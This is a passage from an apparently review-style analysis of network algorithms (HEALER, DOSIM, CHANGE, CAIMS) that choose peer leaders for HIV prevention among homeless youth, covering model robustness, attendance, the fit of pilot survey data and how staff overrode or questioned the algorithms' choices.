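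Randomizing also makes the calculation easier. When choosing a single group, no known efficient method can guarantee even a small share of the best worst-case ratio in every problem of this kind, but such guarantees are possible for lotteries. The version of CHANGE in the Los Angeles trial therefore calculates a lottery, draws several groups from it and keeps the best one. Wilder and colleagues found that this group usually did about as well as the lottery did on average, or better.

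In the DOSIM pilot, the researchers used the same range for p they had considered for HEALER, 0.4 to 0.8. They tested much wider ranges in simulations on two networks of 140 to 170 homeless youth, with four leaders in each of five sessions. The average p could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 for strong ties and from 0 to 0.4 for weak ones, and the chance that an invited person attended could be from 0.2 to 0.8.

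In the worst case, DOSIM informed about 90 percent as many people as a greedy method given the true values. A version that used fixed values of p and assumed full attendance reached about 72 percent. When that version used the same values of p but assumed that half of the invited youth would attend, the gap with DOSIM shrank by roughly half. Allowing for absences therefore helped about as much as allowing for errors in p.

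### CHANGE's simpler search

DOSIM could take hours or days on a powerful computer, which few centers have. For the CHANGE pilot, Wilder and colleagues wanted a method that would run in minutes on a laptop. They made a plan for each of ten values of p between 0 and 1, then calculated how well each plan would do if each of the other values were the true one. CHANGE then used the value whose plan had the highest worst-case ratio.

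These are some of the results for one network of about 150 homeless youth, as percentages of what the same method achieved when it knew p:

| Value used for planning | True p = 0.01 | True p = 0.2 | True p = 0.5 | True p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| 0.2 | 88.7 | 100 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| 0.5 | 85.5 | 95.7 | 100 | 98.8 |
| 0.8 | 84.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 100 |

CHANGE used p = 0.2, which gave at least 88.7 percent of the best result on one network and 92.9 percent on a second. Using 0.5, the staff's original guess, would have given at least 85.5 percent on the first and 88.6 percent on the second. Wilder and colleagues conclude that the exact value of p may not matter much for these networks.

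When p is low, the best leaders cluster in the well-connected core, where people need several leaders near them to have a good chance of getting the message. When p is high, a few leaders are enough for the core, and the others reach more people at the edges. Most of the people a program can reach are in the core, and every plan puts some leaders there, so even a plan made for the wrong p does fairly well.

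The trial used the more elaborate method with lotteries and considered values of p across the full range from 0 to 1. This protects against any error in p, but it also makes the algorithm account for extreme cases. At p = 1, a single leader informs everyone with a path to them in the recorded network, so a second leader in the same connected part adds nothing. Including such values tends to move leaders into small, separate parts of the network, even if the true p is too low for them to reach many people there.

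### When invited youth do not come

A young person who agrees to be a leader may miss the training because they are in jail, staying with relatives or unable to pay for the bus. Each absence leaves a place empty and can change who else the program should train.

Wilder and colleagues illustrate this in the DOSIM paper with two influential youth who have the same friends. If both are likely to attend, the program should invite only one of them. If attendance is poor, it may be better to invite both so that at least one comes.

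Suppose two popular youth share the same ten friends, a third person has four other friends, and leaders who attend always pass on the message. The program has already invited one of the popular youth and can invite one more person. If everyone has a 0.9 chance of attending, inviting the other popular youth reaches 0.9 more friends on average, because it helps only when the first is absent. Inviting the third person reaches 3.6 more. Overlap between leaders is more useful when attendance is poor. If the chance is 0.5, the second popular youth adds 2.5 friends and the third person adds 2.

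The three 2016 pilots replaced absent leaders in different ways. HEALER's model assumed everyone it chose would attend, so when someone didn't, the researchers marked that person unavailable and ran the algorithm again. DOSIM produced a list of substitutes in advance. To find a substitute for a leader, it assumed that leader would be absent, allowed for the chance that others would be too, and picked the person who would then add the most. In the degree-based pilot, staff moved on to the person with the next highest number of ties.

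CHANGE accounts for absences. Based on the pilots, the researchers in the trial assumed that each invited person had a 0.5 chance of attending, independently of the others. After each session, the algorithm treated those who attended as trained and chose whom to invite next. In the eight-person example, if F missed the first session, F's friends would still have no leader near them, so inviting G or H to the next session would become more useful.

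For the pilot version of CHANGE, Wilder and colleagues proved that this approach informs at least 39 percent as many people as the best possible plan that adapts to attendance, provided that p and the network are correct. The proof assumes that each young person is either present or absent for the whole program. Under that assumption, someone who missed one session because they couldn't pay for the bus would never be worth inviting again, even if staff could give them a bus ticket.

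One invited leader's attendance may also depend on another's, because homeless youth often visit centers with their friends. If a group of friends goes elsewhere for the day, several invited leaders may be missing at once.

### Why a longer list can backfire

Staff usually have four or five days to find and invite people for a session. Inviting more youth than the session can hold is risky because too many may accept, and staff consider it unethical to withdraw an invitation. *Please be an Influencer?* (Yadav, Noothigattu and colleagues, 2018) shows that staff can end up with worse leaders if they try to avoid this risk by asking an algorithm for twice as many names as there are places, then inviting people one at a time until the session is full.

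In their example, the program has one place, p = 0.5, and leaders can inform only their direct friends. The three candidates are X, Y and Z. X has six friends, three shared with Y and the other three with Z. Y and Z have five friends each and none in common.

| Leaders | Expected number of friends informed |
|---|---|
| X | 3 |
| Y or Z | 2.5 |
| X and Y, or X and Z | 4.75 |
| Y and Z | 5 |

X is the best single leader and would inform 3 people on average. But if staff ask for the best pair, the algorithm instead recommends Y and Z, who reach ten different people between them. Since there is only one place, staff train whichever of the two accepts first, and that leader informs 2.5 people on average.

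The loss can be larger in a second example, where the best single leader informs 3 people on average and the longer list pairs this person with someone who informs only 1.5. If the weaker candidate accepts first, the program loses half its expected reach. If the stronger one is unavailable, the list leaves only the weaker one, although another person in the network would inform 2.5.

In simulations on artificial networks, too, fewer people heard the message as the list got longer. A better approach is to invite the best candidate first and, if that fails, work out who is best among those remaining.

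### CAIMS and its field test

CAIMS follows this approach and also decides when to check attendance. At each step, it recommends checking whether certain youth are at the center that day, inviting some of them, or stopping until the next day. Checking first is useful because an acceptance is final. In the second example, staff who know that the strongest candidate is away can wait a day instead of giving the only place to the weakest.

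Like HEALER, CAIMS uses a partially observable decision process, but its main unknown is who is at the center. It assumes that friends tend to come together, so finding one person raises the estimated chance of finding their friends. In simulations on networks of about 160 homeless youth, its leaders informed about 25 percent more people than leaders chosen by a greedy method, with or without a longer list. Yadav and colleagues did not compare CAIMS with a method that simply replans after each refusal, as the researchers did with HEALER, so the value of the extra complexity is unclear.

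The researchers also tried CAIMS with 54 young people at a Los Angeles homeless shelter. They built the network from social media contacts and used staff observations to estimate who was likely to be there. Over three days, they followed plans from CAIMS, the greedy method, and the greedy method with a longer list; each plan was for a session of four leaders. Of the 18 invitations, 14 failed because the young person was unavailable or declined.

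Yadav and colleagues simulated how the message would spread from the people each method selected, and report that CAIMS spread 31 percent more influence than the other methods. They did not measure how many youth heard the message. With only four successful invitations, the test provides much stronger evidence that invitations often fail than that CAIMS chooses better leaders.

A success rate of 4 in 18, or 22 percent, is far below the 50 percent assumed in the Los Angeles trial. If each invitation had an even chance of success, a result this low would occur about 1.5 percent of the time. The two rates may not be fully comparable, because CAIMS counted youth whom staff could not find, and attendance may differ between centers.

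To fill 12 places, staff would need to send 24 invitations on average if 50 percent succeeded, and 54 if 22 percent did. In a program with 60 young people, 54 invitations would include almost everyone. Whichever algorithm drew up the list, the leaders would then be mostly those who happened to be around and willing, and few would be youth who rarely visit.

### Errors that robustness to p does not cover

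A high worst-case ratio protects a program against entering the wrong value for p in the cascade model, but not against errors in the model itself, because f(S, p) and OPT(p) both come from that model. A ratio of 0.9 means 90 percent of what the model predicts for the best group, which may be far from what any group would achieve at the center.

CHANGE, for example, uses the same p for every tie. In the eight-person example with p = 0.3, A and F inform 3.85 people on average, and A and B inform 3.53. But suppose F, G and H are friends only on Facebook and never talk about health. Then no information passes along the ties around F, and the total for A and F falls to 3.25, so A and B are the better pair. Considering more values of p would not reveal this mistake if each value applied to every tie. DOSIM could allow for it only if staff had labeled those ties as weak.

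Robustness also does not help when the objective is wrong. With p either 0.1 or 0.9, the smallest ratio was 0.99 for A and F and only 0.64 for A and B. An earlier section supposed that C, D and E have five times the others' risk of HIV. If the program weights people by that risk and counts only those whom leaders reach, the smallest ratio becomes 0.62 for A and F and 0.84 for A and B. The method now recommends A and B instead of A and F, although the network and the values of p have not changed.

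## Checking the model of spread against what young people reported

HEALER and DOSIM chose leaders by simulating how a message would pass along recorded friendships. In the 2016 pilots, researchers could compare those simulations with real conversations about HIV for the first time. Far more young people heard the message when the algorithms chose the leaders than under degree-based selection, but many of them had no recorded tie to a leader.

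### Results of the 2016 pilots

*Influence Maximization in the Field*, by Yadav, Wilder and colleagues, compares the three pilots. A month after the last round of training, the researchers asked participants whether anyone in the study had talked to them about HIV prevention.

| | HEALER | DOSIM | Degree-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth enrolled | 62 | 56 | 55 |
| Leaders trained | 11 | 10 | 11 |
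| Share who took the one-month survey | 73% | 73% | 65% |
| Non-leaders who had heard the message | about 70% | about 70% | about 27% |
| Informed, previously untested non-leaders who then took an HIV test | 37% | 25% | 0% |

"Previously untested" means the person had not taken an HIV test in the six months before the program. The researchers left out everyone else because those people were already doing what the program recommended.

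The percentages in the last row probably describe very few people. *Have You Heard?* (Petering, Rice and colleagues, 2018) covers 117 youth, the combined enrollment of the HEALER and degree-based pilots. About a third of the non-leaders had no recent test at the start. If the same was true of those who heard the message, the 37 percent for HEALER is a share of about eight people, and the zero for degree-based selection is a share of two or three. Even if each of those two or three had a 37 percent chance of taking a test, there would still be a 25 to 40 percent chance that none of them did.

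Among all non-leaders in that combined group, the share with a recent test rose from 67 to 76 percent in a month, which could be due to chance. Among leaders, it rose from 68 to 95 percent. The training may therefore have increased testing more than the conversations did.

Rice and colleagues compared the same two pilots after three months. HIV testing had risen by 18.8 percent in the HEALER pilot and 8.1 percent in the degree-based one. Condom use had risen by 12.1 and 3.3 percent respectively for anal sex, and by 29.2 and 23.7 percent for vaginal sex. These figures include the peer leaders, who may account for much of the change. The condom results are hard to reconcile with Rice and colleagues' first report on HEALER, in which the share of youth having unprotected sex stayed at about 65 percent.

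### Why the algorithms seemed to do better

Yadav and colleagues attribute the difference in reach to the leaders' positions in the network. In the degree-based pilot, a much larger share of ties joined two leaders and so could not carry the message to anyone new. The researchers also divided each network into four parts with few ties between them. HEALER chose leaders from all four parts in every round, while degree-based selection missed about half the parts in a typical round. DOSIM covered no more parts than degree-based selection did, so the researchers attribute its success to the small number of ties between its leaders.

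The comparison's obvious weakness is that each method was tested in only one network. The HEALER and degree-based pilots took place at the same center six months apart, with different youth, and the DOSIM pilot took place elsewhere. A change in staff, season or the mood of one group of leaders could have affected a whole pilot. The algorithm also didn't fully determine who became a leader. HEALER selected 24 young people, staff managed to contact 16, and 11 took part.

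Yadav and colleagues tried to rule out other causes. The three networks were similar in density and in the typical number of steps between two people, although people with a friend in common were much more likely to know each other in HEALER's network. They then simulated all three methods on the degree-based pilot's network with p = 0.6. HEALER informed 53 percent more non-leaders than degree-based selection, and DOSIM informed 76 percent more.

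The researchers also simulated each pilot with the leaders who had served in it. For HEALER and degree-based selection, the simulated totals came within about 10 percent of the real ones, which the researchers took as evidence that the choice of leaders, rather than some outside factor, had produced the results. In the DOSIM simulation, the message reached about 40 percent of non-leaders, but about 70 percent of those surveyed had heard it. These checks depend on the accuracy of the cascade model, and totals alone cannot show whether the message reached the people the model predicted.

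### Who heard the message

*Activating the "Breakfast Club"* (Hu, Wilder and colleagues, 2018) checks the model person by person, using follow-up answers from 85 non-leaders in the three pilots. It groups these participants by their connection to the leaders in the recorded network. "Direct" means a tie to at least one leader, "indirect" means a path only through other people, and "isolated" means no path to any leader. An isolated person could still have friends, but none with a path to a leader.

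| Pilot | Direct | Indirect | Isolated | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEALER | 15 of 21 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 25 of 34 |
| DOSIM | 5 of 6 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 9 | 18 of 25 |
| Degree-based selection | 5 of 12 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 26 |
| All three | 25 of 39 (64%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 52 of 85 (61%) |

Under the cascade model, isolated people cannot hear the message, but in the pilots, isolated youth heard it about as often as the leaders' friends did.

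Hu and colleagues write that half of the informed youth had no path to a leader, but by their own counts it was about a third (17 of 52). They may have meant the youth with no direct tie to a leader, who made up about half (27 of 52).

The number of leaders a person knew did not predict whether they heard the message in the HEALER pilot, either. The correlation was −0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.28. The cascade model predicted 0.49, well above that range. The results from the other two pilots are less clear because their intervals extend to about 0.5, which allows for a moderate relationship.

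The isolated youth also distort the estimate of p. In the model of the HEALER pilot, the message cannot reach the six isolated youth, so 25 of the other 28 people have to hear it to match the real total. That requires a p of about 0.84, at which 99 percent of the leaders' friends would hear the message, but only 71 percent did. In the DOSIM pilot, no value of p is high enough to match the survey. The recorded network had so many separate pieces that the message could reach at most 68 percent of non-leaders, but 72 percent of those surveyed reported hearing it.

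These counts also weaken Yadav and colleagues' explanation that degree-based selection did poorly because its leaders were badly placed. Bad placement should have left fewer youth near a leader, but those who were near one should have heard the message as often as in the other pilots. In the degree-based pilot, 12 of the 26 youth had a direct tie to a leader, compared with 6 of 25 in the DOSIM pilot. Only 5 of those 12 heard the message, compared with 20 of the 27 youth with direct ties in the other two pilots combined.

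If direct, indirect and isolated youth in the degree-based pilot had each heard at the same rates as in the other two pilots, about 20 of the 26 would have heard instead of 9. The degree-based leaders seem to have talked to fewer youth in all three groups, including their own friends. *Effects of a Three-Group Social Network Intervention on Sexual Health Conversations* (DiGuiseppi, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the later Los Angeles trial, conversations about sexual health increased under both CHANGE and degree-based selection, with no significant difference between them.

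Some of the gap between the pilots could come from who answered the survey, but degree-based selection would still come last if nobody missing from Hu and colleagues' counts had heard the message. The shares informed would then be 49 percent for HEALER, 39 percent for DOSIM and 20 percent for degree-based selection.

### How isolated youth could have heard

One possible explanation is that the survey missed some ties, but Hu and colleagues doubt that this explains much. Earlier studies of homeless youth and high school students also found many isolated people, so isolation is normal in such groups. The researchers add that people tend to report their closest and most frequent contacts, who are the most likely to pass on a message. Missing only weak ties should have made the cascade model look better than it was.

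That second argument is less convincing for these pilots, which relied heavily on Facebook, because a list of Facebook friends doesn't favor close relationships.

By a rough calculation, hidden ties could explain how about 6 of the 15 isolated youth in the HEALER and DOSIM pilots heard, but 14 of them actually heard. The calculation assumes that isolated youth knew leaders as often as any two people in those networks knew each other, which was 8 and 6 percent of the time. With 10 or 11 leaders, about half of the 15 would then know at least one. If 74 percent of those had a conversation, as the leaders' recorded friends did, about 6 would have heard.

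Leaders may also have talked to people they did not know. In the HEALER pilot, Rice and colleagues encouraged this by asking leaders to focus on the other youth in a private Facebook group, all of whom were in the study. A leader could therefore contact any participant, friend or not. A drop-in center also brings people together every day, and a leader who has to report at weekly check-ins may well start a conversation with someone sitting alone.

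The program could also have created new friendships after the researchers recorded the network. *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks* (2025) describes a program that changed which friendships lasted. Where only a few villagers took part, friendships between participants and non-participants were generally less likely to end than friendships in villages without the program.

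Finally, some youth may have reported conversations that never happened. The survey listed the leaders' names and asked participants how far they agreed with the statement "The conversation was awkward." Those who had not talked to a leader could choose an answer that said so. Hu and colleagues count any other answer as a conversation, but someone hurrying through the survey could have chosen a rating without having talked to a leader.

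The degree-based pilot suggests that mistaken reports were too rare to explain the results. In that pilot, only 3 of 10 isolated youth reported a conversation. Even if each isolated youth had a 50% chance of falsely reporting one, the chance that at least 14 of the 15 in the other two pilots would do so is about 1 in 2,000.

The wording also means that a young person who heard about HIV testing from a friend, but never talked to a leader, would count as uninformed. The one-month question that Yadav and colleagues describe was broader and covered conversations with anyone in the study. If Hu and colleagues' counts rest on the narrower question, they cannot show whether the message traveled beyond the people leaders talked to. In the cascade model, this further spread makes choosing leaders complicated. The counts would instead show that 27 of 52 reported conversations were between a leader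 and someone with no recorded tie to any leader.

Conversations with strangers are probably the main explanation, with hidden ties accounting for some of the rest. The difference affects what a center should spend money on. If the message spread through hidden ties, a better map of friendships would help the center choose better leaders. But if leaders will talk to anyone in the building, the map matters less, and the center may do better to choose outgoing leaders and ask them to approach people who are often alone.

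### How influence fades with distance

Larger studies do find that distance in a network matters. *Diffusion of a Peer-Led Suicide Preventive Intervention* (Pickering, Wyman and colleagues, 2018) followed 3,730 students in 20 US high schools for a year while 533 trained peer leaders promoted ways of coping and asking for help. At the end, the students reported whether a friend or another student had talked to them about the program or its ideas.

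| Closest peer leader | Students who reported such a conversation |
|---|---|
| A friend | 68.6% |
| A friend of a friend | 55% |
| Three or more steps away | 40% |
| Student with no friendship ties | 43.8% |

The last row covers 80 students who named no friends and whom nobody named. They heard less often than the leaders' friends, but about as often as students three or more steps away. The pilots may have been too small to show such a gradual decline with distance. Still, in both the pilots and the schools, people with no recorded friends could be reached. The schools also had posters and presentations, which could have started conversations without any leader.

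In *Peer influence decay and behavioral diffusion in adolescent networks*, Wang, Butts and colleagues (2026) used data on 3,154 students in two US schools to simulate programs that persuade some heavy smokers to smoke less. The effect on other students fell by roughly the same proportion with each step through the network and extended up to three steps. It faded more slowly in the school with the denser network. In the simulations, working with the best-connected 10 to 30 percent reduced smoking most, with little further gain beyond 40 to 50 percent.

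An exponential decline is less obvious than it may seem. Influence weakens along each path, but two people who are far apart may have many paths between them. Murray-Watters, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decay of Impact with Network Distance in Linear Diffusion Processes*, worked out the combined effect for a standard model in which each person's attitude depends on a weighted sum of their contacts' attitudes. For two people d steps apart:

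total influence is approximately proportional to (γ × λ)^d.

Here γ is the strength of influence along one tie, and λ, the largest eigenvalue of the network, tends to be higher when people have more ties. The product γλ has to be below 1. If γ = 0.1 and λ = 5, influence halves with each step. In a denser network with λ = 8, it falls by only a fifth per step, which fits the difference between Wang and colleagues' two schools. The formula also multiplies by a score for each of the two people, so well-connected people have and receive more influence at any distance.

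Some kinds of influence fall more slowly than this. *Network-distance decay of perceived online social support* (2026) examined how supported users of the online platform Pigg Party felt, at distances of one to six steps, and found that a power law fitted the decline with distance better than an exponential curve. If influence at two steps is half of what it is at one step, an exponential decline leaves 3 percent of the one-step influence at six steps, while a power law leaves 17 percent. But the researchers estimated both distance and support partly from the same records of who interacted with whom, which could exaggerate the link between close contacts.

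Pickering and colleagues' study is the only one of these with real data on whether a program's message reached people with no ties. The others measure or simulate influence along recorded connections, so they can't show how often it spreads between people without a recorded connection.

### The Activation Jump Model

Hu and colleagues proposed a model that allows leaders to talk to people they are not connected to. In the Activation Jump Model, only leaders spread the message, and it works in three steps:

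1. Each leader makes a random number of attempts to inform someone. The average is the leader's number of friends multiplied by a team factor, h.
2. For each attempt, the leader picks someone who has not yet heard. A person d steps away gets a weight of 1/d, and a person with no path to the leader gets a weight of 0.1.
3. The attempt succeeds with probability p.

The team factor is the same for all leaders in a group of k:

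h = 1 − (number of ties between leaders) / k, or zero if this is negative.

The factor h reflects the idea that leaders from different social circles motivate each other, while a group of close friends does less. In the eight-person example, A and F have 3 and 2 friends and no tie to each other, so h = 1 and they make 5 attempts on average. If the program adds A's friend C as a third leader, h falls to 2/3. The three leaders have 7 friends in total, so they make only 7 × 2/3 ≈ 4.7 attempts on average. Adding a leader has reduced the spread, which can never happen in the cascade model.

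Hu and colleagues compared the models by pairing informed young people with uninformed ones and measuring how often each model gave the informed person the higher chance of hearing the message. Guessing would score 50 percent. They also tested the linear threshold model, in which people adopt a message once enough of their contacts have it.

| Pilot | Activation Jump Model | Independent cascade | Linear threshold |
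|---|---|---|---|
| HEALER | 77% | 48% | 44% |
| DOSIM | 75% | 46% | 34% |
| Degree-based selection | 61% | 29% | 20% |

The new model's scores are 60 to 110 percent higher than the cascade model's. Hu and colleagues gave the cascade model an advantage by choosing the p that suited it best and using the same p for their own model. But with 25 to 34 people in each pilot, chance alone could move a score by 20 points or more. Hu and colleagues also designed their model after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it on a new program. The team factor is especially uncertain because it has to explain differences between only three groups of leaders.

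The published model also predicts no conversations in the degree-based pilot, where nine young people reported having one. By Yadav and colleagues' figures, that pilot had roughly 19 ties between its 11 leaders, which makes h zero. HEALER's leaders had about 12 ties between them, which also makes h zero.

The reported scores also don't fit the model as described. No two connected people in these networks were more than eight steps apart, so anyone with a path to a leader had a weight of at least 1/8, or 0.125. Isolated youth had a weight of 0.1 for every leader, so the model always ranked them least likely to hear. But 8 of the 18 informed youth in the DOSIM pilot were isolated. With that ranking, the model could order at most 62 percent of the pairs correctly, well below the reported 75 percent. Hu and colleagues must have used different settings or a different scoring method from those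 they describe. The evidence that leaders talked to people outside their recorded ties is much stronger than the evidence for this model.

### Why a matching total proves little

Hu and colleagues also showed that a wrong model can easily produce the right total. They simulated the spread from ten randomly chosen leaders in three networks, including one of 142 homeless youth. By changing p, they could make the cascade model match almost any share of people informed. The close match that Yadav and colleagues found for two of the three pilots is therefore weak evidence that the message spread as HEALER assumed.

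In the eight-person example, different patterns of spread can produce the same total. Suppose the program trains A and B, and two of the other six young people hear the message. The cascade model with one attempt per tie gives an average of two when p = 0.42, with C, D and E each having a 67 percent chance of hearing the message and F, G and H having none. But the average is also two if leaders talk to anyone at the center and each of the six has a 33 percent chance.

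The two explanations lead to different advice. In the cascade model, training A and F instead would raise the average from 2 to 2.8, but if leaders talk to everyone equally, it would make no difference. A center that knew only the total could not tell whether choosing leaders by algorithm was worth the effort.

Leaders chosen with the wrong model can still do well. Hu and colleagues picked leaders using each of the three models and simulated how they would do under the other two. In the network of homeless youth, the leaders always achieved at least 96 percent of the best result for the model being simulated. One reason is that the cascade and jump models both favor spreading leaders across the network. In other cases, the models can rank leaders differently. The Activation Jump Model ranks A and B above A and F because A and B have more friends in total and its penalty applies to leaders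 who are friends with each other, not to leaders who share friends.

Errors about individuals matter more when a program cares who hears the message. Risk weights and fairness rules both depend on each person's chance of hearing it, and the simulations of fairness among homeless youth calculated those chances with the cascade model. If isolated youth actually hear the message as often as everyone else, a fairness rule could give training places to a group that leaders would have reached anyway and miss a group that leaders avoid. To check, a program could ask young people which leader they talked to, whether they already knew that person, and whether they heard the message from anyone else.

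## How staff and young people changed the algorithm's choices

The young people an algorithm recommended often did not become peer leaders. In the HEALER pilot, 24 recommendations produced 11 trained leaders. Staff and young people could change the outcome by adding friendships to the network, replacing someone on the list or declining to serve. Problems in one pilot also led the researchers to redesign the next. The published accounts document some of these changes much better than others.

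| Change | What the researchers documented | What they did not report |
|---|---|---|
| Adding ties | Leaders gave information about 13 uncertain ties per training round, on average | How many ties staff added in the pilots, and whether these changed who was chosen |
| Replacing a recommended leader | Staff were free to do so | Whether they ever did, and why |
| Declining or not appearing | 13 of HEALER's 24 choices did not serve, and 14 of 18 invitations failed in the CAIMS test | For the CAIMS test, how many youth refused and how many staff could not find |
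| Redesigning the program | Interviews replaced Facebook, CHANGE replaced ARISEN, and CHANGE allowed for absences | Whether staff, youth or researchers first raised each problem |

At Safe Place for Youth, the center in the HEALER pilot, staff suggested corrections to the Facebook network before the algorithm used it. The original plan, described by Yadav, Chan and colleagues in *POMDPs for Assisting Homeless Shelters*, gave staff a larger role. A statistical method would estimate the chance that each missing friendship existed, and staff would decide how likely a friendship had to be before HEALER used it. Staff would also estimate how likely a message was to pass between each pair of friends. In the pilot, the researchers used the same probabilities for everyone, so staff could not adjust them even if they knew that one young person never listened to another.

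### No record of overrides

HEALER's design let staff reject a recommendation, but no published account of the Los Angeles deployments includes a log of rejections or the reasons for them.

If staff don't log when they reject a young person the algorithm selected, the rejection can be mistaken for a failure to reach them. In the HEALER pilot, staff never reached 8 of the 24 youth selected. A staff member who doubted that a young person would make a good leader might have looked for them less hard, and the pilot's figures would count the young person as not contacted. There is no evidence that this happened, but the figures cannot rule it out.

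The missing reasons also matter for setting the objective. If staff had recorded that they repeatedly passed over young people in crisis, the researchers would have learned that the algorithm should account for the burden of being a leader. If the recorded reason had been that the youth were not popular, the researchers would have learned that staff were returning to the method the algorithm was meant to improve on. A log could also show whether rejections fell mostly on one racial group or on transgender youth. For each change, staff could record who was recommended, who was trained, who made the decision, and a short reason. The log would not need participants' names, because each participant in the HEALER pilot already had a three-digit number.

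### Staff wanted reasons

Staff at Safe Place for Youth liked HEALER overall, but its choices surprised them because they were used to picking popular youth. They wanted to know why its choices were better than their own. In *HEALER*, a short 2016 paper demonstrating the software, Yadav, Kamar and colleagues call this surprise a possible barrier to wider use.

*POMDPs for Assisting Homeless Shelters* attributes the surprise to the difficulty of the calculation, since people are poor at working out expected results over several steps. The researchers planned software, which they also called a "persuasion system," to "justify" HEALER's choices. It would give reasons that fit what staff already believed, for example by describing the chosen youth as central and popular, even though HEALER had chosen them on other grounds. The researchers distinguished this from explaining the choices, which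 would mean describing how HEALER had calculated them.

In the eight-person example, a true explanation can be short. Staff who would rather choose A and B than A and F need to be told only that A and B have the same three friends, while F has two friends whom nobody else can reach. Staff can check this against what they know, and someone may reply that F no longer speaks to either of those friends. They could not check a vaguer explanation, such as that A and F are well placed in the network.

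To find out how people choose, the researchers built an online game for paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks. Players picked two people in each of eight networks, then chose the best of four answers for each network (their own, HEALER's, and two based on simple measures of position). If most players had recognized HEALER's answer as the best, staff would probably not have needed an explanation system.

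### The explanation system and its test

In *Explanations Systems for Influential Maximizations Algorithms*, Yadav, Rahmattalabi and colleagues (2017) later presented XplainIM, a system designed to work with any influence-maximization algorithm. They generated 100 artificial networks of 20 people each. For each network, they took the pair of leaders HEALER chose and 20 random pairs, and described every pair by 20 features, such as its number of friends. They then built decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to tell HEALER's pairs from the random ones.

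When a user prefers a different pair from HEALER's, XplainIM finds the first question in a tree that separates the two pairs and puts it into a standard sentence. In the eight-person example, the user might read that their pair has three mutual friends, that the best pair has none, and that a pair must have at most one to be the best.

XplainIM favors trees that use easily understood features. The researchers measured how easy each feature was by asking 35 Mechanical Turk workers to calculate it for a small network. The number of friends was the easiest and received a weight of 1. Betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others, received a weight of 0. XplainIM therefore tends to explain choices by popularity when it can, and staff already thought about the choice that way. These explanations describe how HEALER's pairs differ from random pairs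 and may have little to do with why HEALER chose them.

About 200 Mechanical Turk workers tested the system. Each picked two leaders from a 20-person network. Most then saw an explanation of why HEALER's pair was better, and all could revise their choice. The table compares workers who saw a one-feature explanation with those who saw none.

| After revising, the worker's pair | No explanation | One-feature explanation |
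|---|---|---|
| Was the same as HEALER's | about 4% | about 8.5% |
| Met the condition in the explanation | 24% | 36% |
| Moved toward the condition | 46% | about 60% |

The groups must overlap, because the last column adds up to more than 100 percent. Longer explanations with several features did worse than no explanation. Fewer than 5 percent of workers who saw them met the conditions, compared with about 25 percent of those who saw no explanation. Workers also rated the longer explanations as harder to understand. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because several conditions are harder to meet than one.

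The results show that some people will follow a short instruction about a network diagram, but more than 90 percent still did not choose HEALER's pair. Yadav and colleagues did not report whether the revised pairs would have informed more people, or whether workers understood HEALER any better.

### When an objection contains information

XplainIM is formally defined on the assumption that the user is mistaken, so it has no way to show that the user is right. Its inputs are a network, the algorithm's choice, and a choice that the user "wrongly thinks is the optimal solution," and its output is a sentence explaining why the algorithm's choice is better.

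This was reasonable for Mechanical Turk workers, who saw only dots and lines and knew nothing about the people represented. But staff at a drop-in center may know that a recommended young person has just relapsed, is afraid of someone else in the training group, or will leave town next week. The network data include none of this, so if an explanation persuades staff to drop their objection, the program chooses its peer leaders without that information.

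The 2016 pilots also give a reason to doubt that HEALER's choices were correct. Many isolated youth heard the message, which is impossible under HEALER's model of how information spreads. Staff who found its choices strange may have been poor at calculating expected values, as the researchers believed, but they may also have had a better idea of who talks to whom.

A safer system would explain the choice and then prompt staff for information it had left out. If staff object to F because the friendship with G has ended, the researchers can remove that tie and run the algorithm again. But if staff object because F is in crisis, correcting the network won't help, because the problem is with the objective.

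In 2017, Yadav and colleagues wrote that explanations were needed before large-scale use. By 2020, the researchers thought explanations mattered less. In *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth*, Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020) write that explainability was not a first-order requirement in their experience. They argue that an algorithm can solve a complicated problem internally as long as people can work with it simply and reliably.

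The Los Angeles trial gives some support to the later view, since three centers took part and none of the published accounts mentions XplainIM. But the research team led the training in that trial and had offered services at the centers for ten years. Staff who ran the program alone, with software from people they didn't know, might want more reasons. Staff may also have useful objections to an algorithm's list even when their center goes along with it.

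### How HEALER replans after a change

HEALER can continue after staff change its recommendation because it makes a new plan after each training session, based on who has been trained, whether or not it recommended them.

Yadav tested the effect of changing HEALER's choices by simulating ten sessions of four leaders each and replacing some of the recommended groups with random ones. With two random groups, the 40 leaders still informed about 100 other people, and Yadav concluded that HEALER was highly tolerant of deviations.

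The test was easy. If it used one of the two networks that Yadav used for most simulations, which had 150 to 170 members, the program trained about a quarter of the members. That left only 110 to 130 others to inform, and almost any large group of leaders would reach many of them. The choice of leaders matters more in a program that trains 11 of 62 youth.

Random changes also differ from those staff would make. In the eight-person example, suppose A is already a leader, HEALER recommends F as the second, and staff reject F.

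| Second leader | Expected number informed |
|---|---|
| F, as recommended | 5.41 |
| G or H, after HEALER replans without F | 5.16 |
| A random choice from everyone except A and F | about 4.4 |
| B, because staff also reject G and H | 4.25 |

Rejecting one peer leader does little harm if HEALER can choose the replacement. But staff who distrust F may distrust F's friends for the same reason, and rejecting them all would leave that circle without a leader. Yadav's simulation made random changes, which rarely all fall within one circle of friends, so it provides little evidence about this case.

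The simulation also counts every change as a departure from the best plan, even when staff have good reasons for it. Suppose staff replace F with B because F is about to move to another city. The expected number of people informed falls from 5.41 to 4.25 in HEALER's calculation. But if F leaves before talking to anyone, training A and F would inform only 3.41 of the people who remain, so the change raises the expected number to 4.25.

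HEALER would also need the reason staff rejected F. Marking F as unavailable for training, as the researchers did with absent youth in the pilot, would leave F in the network. HEALER might then recommend G next, on the assumption that F would carry the message from G to H.

### Whom adults choose in schools

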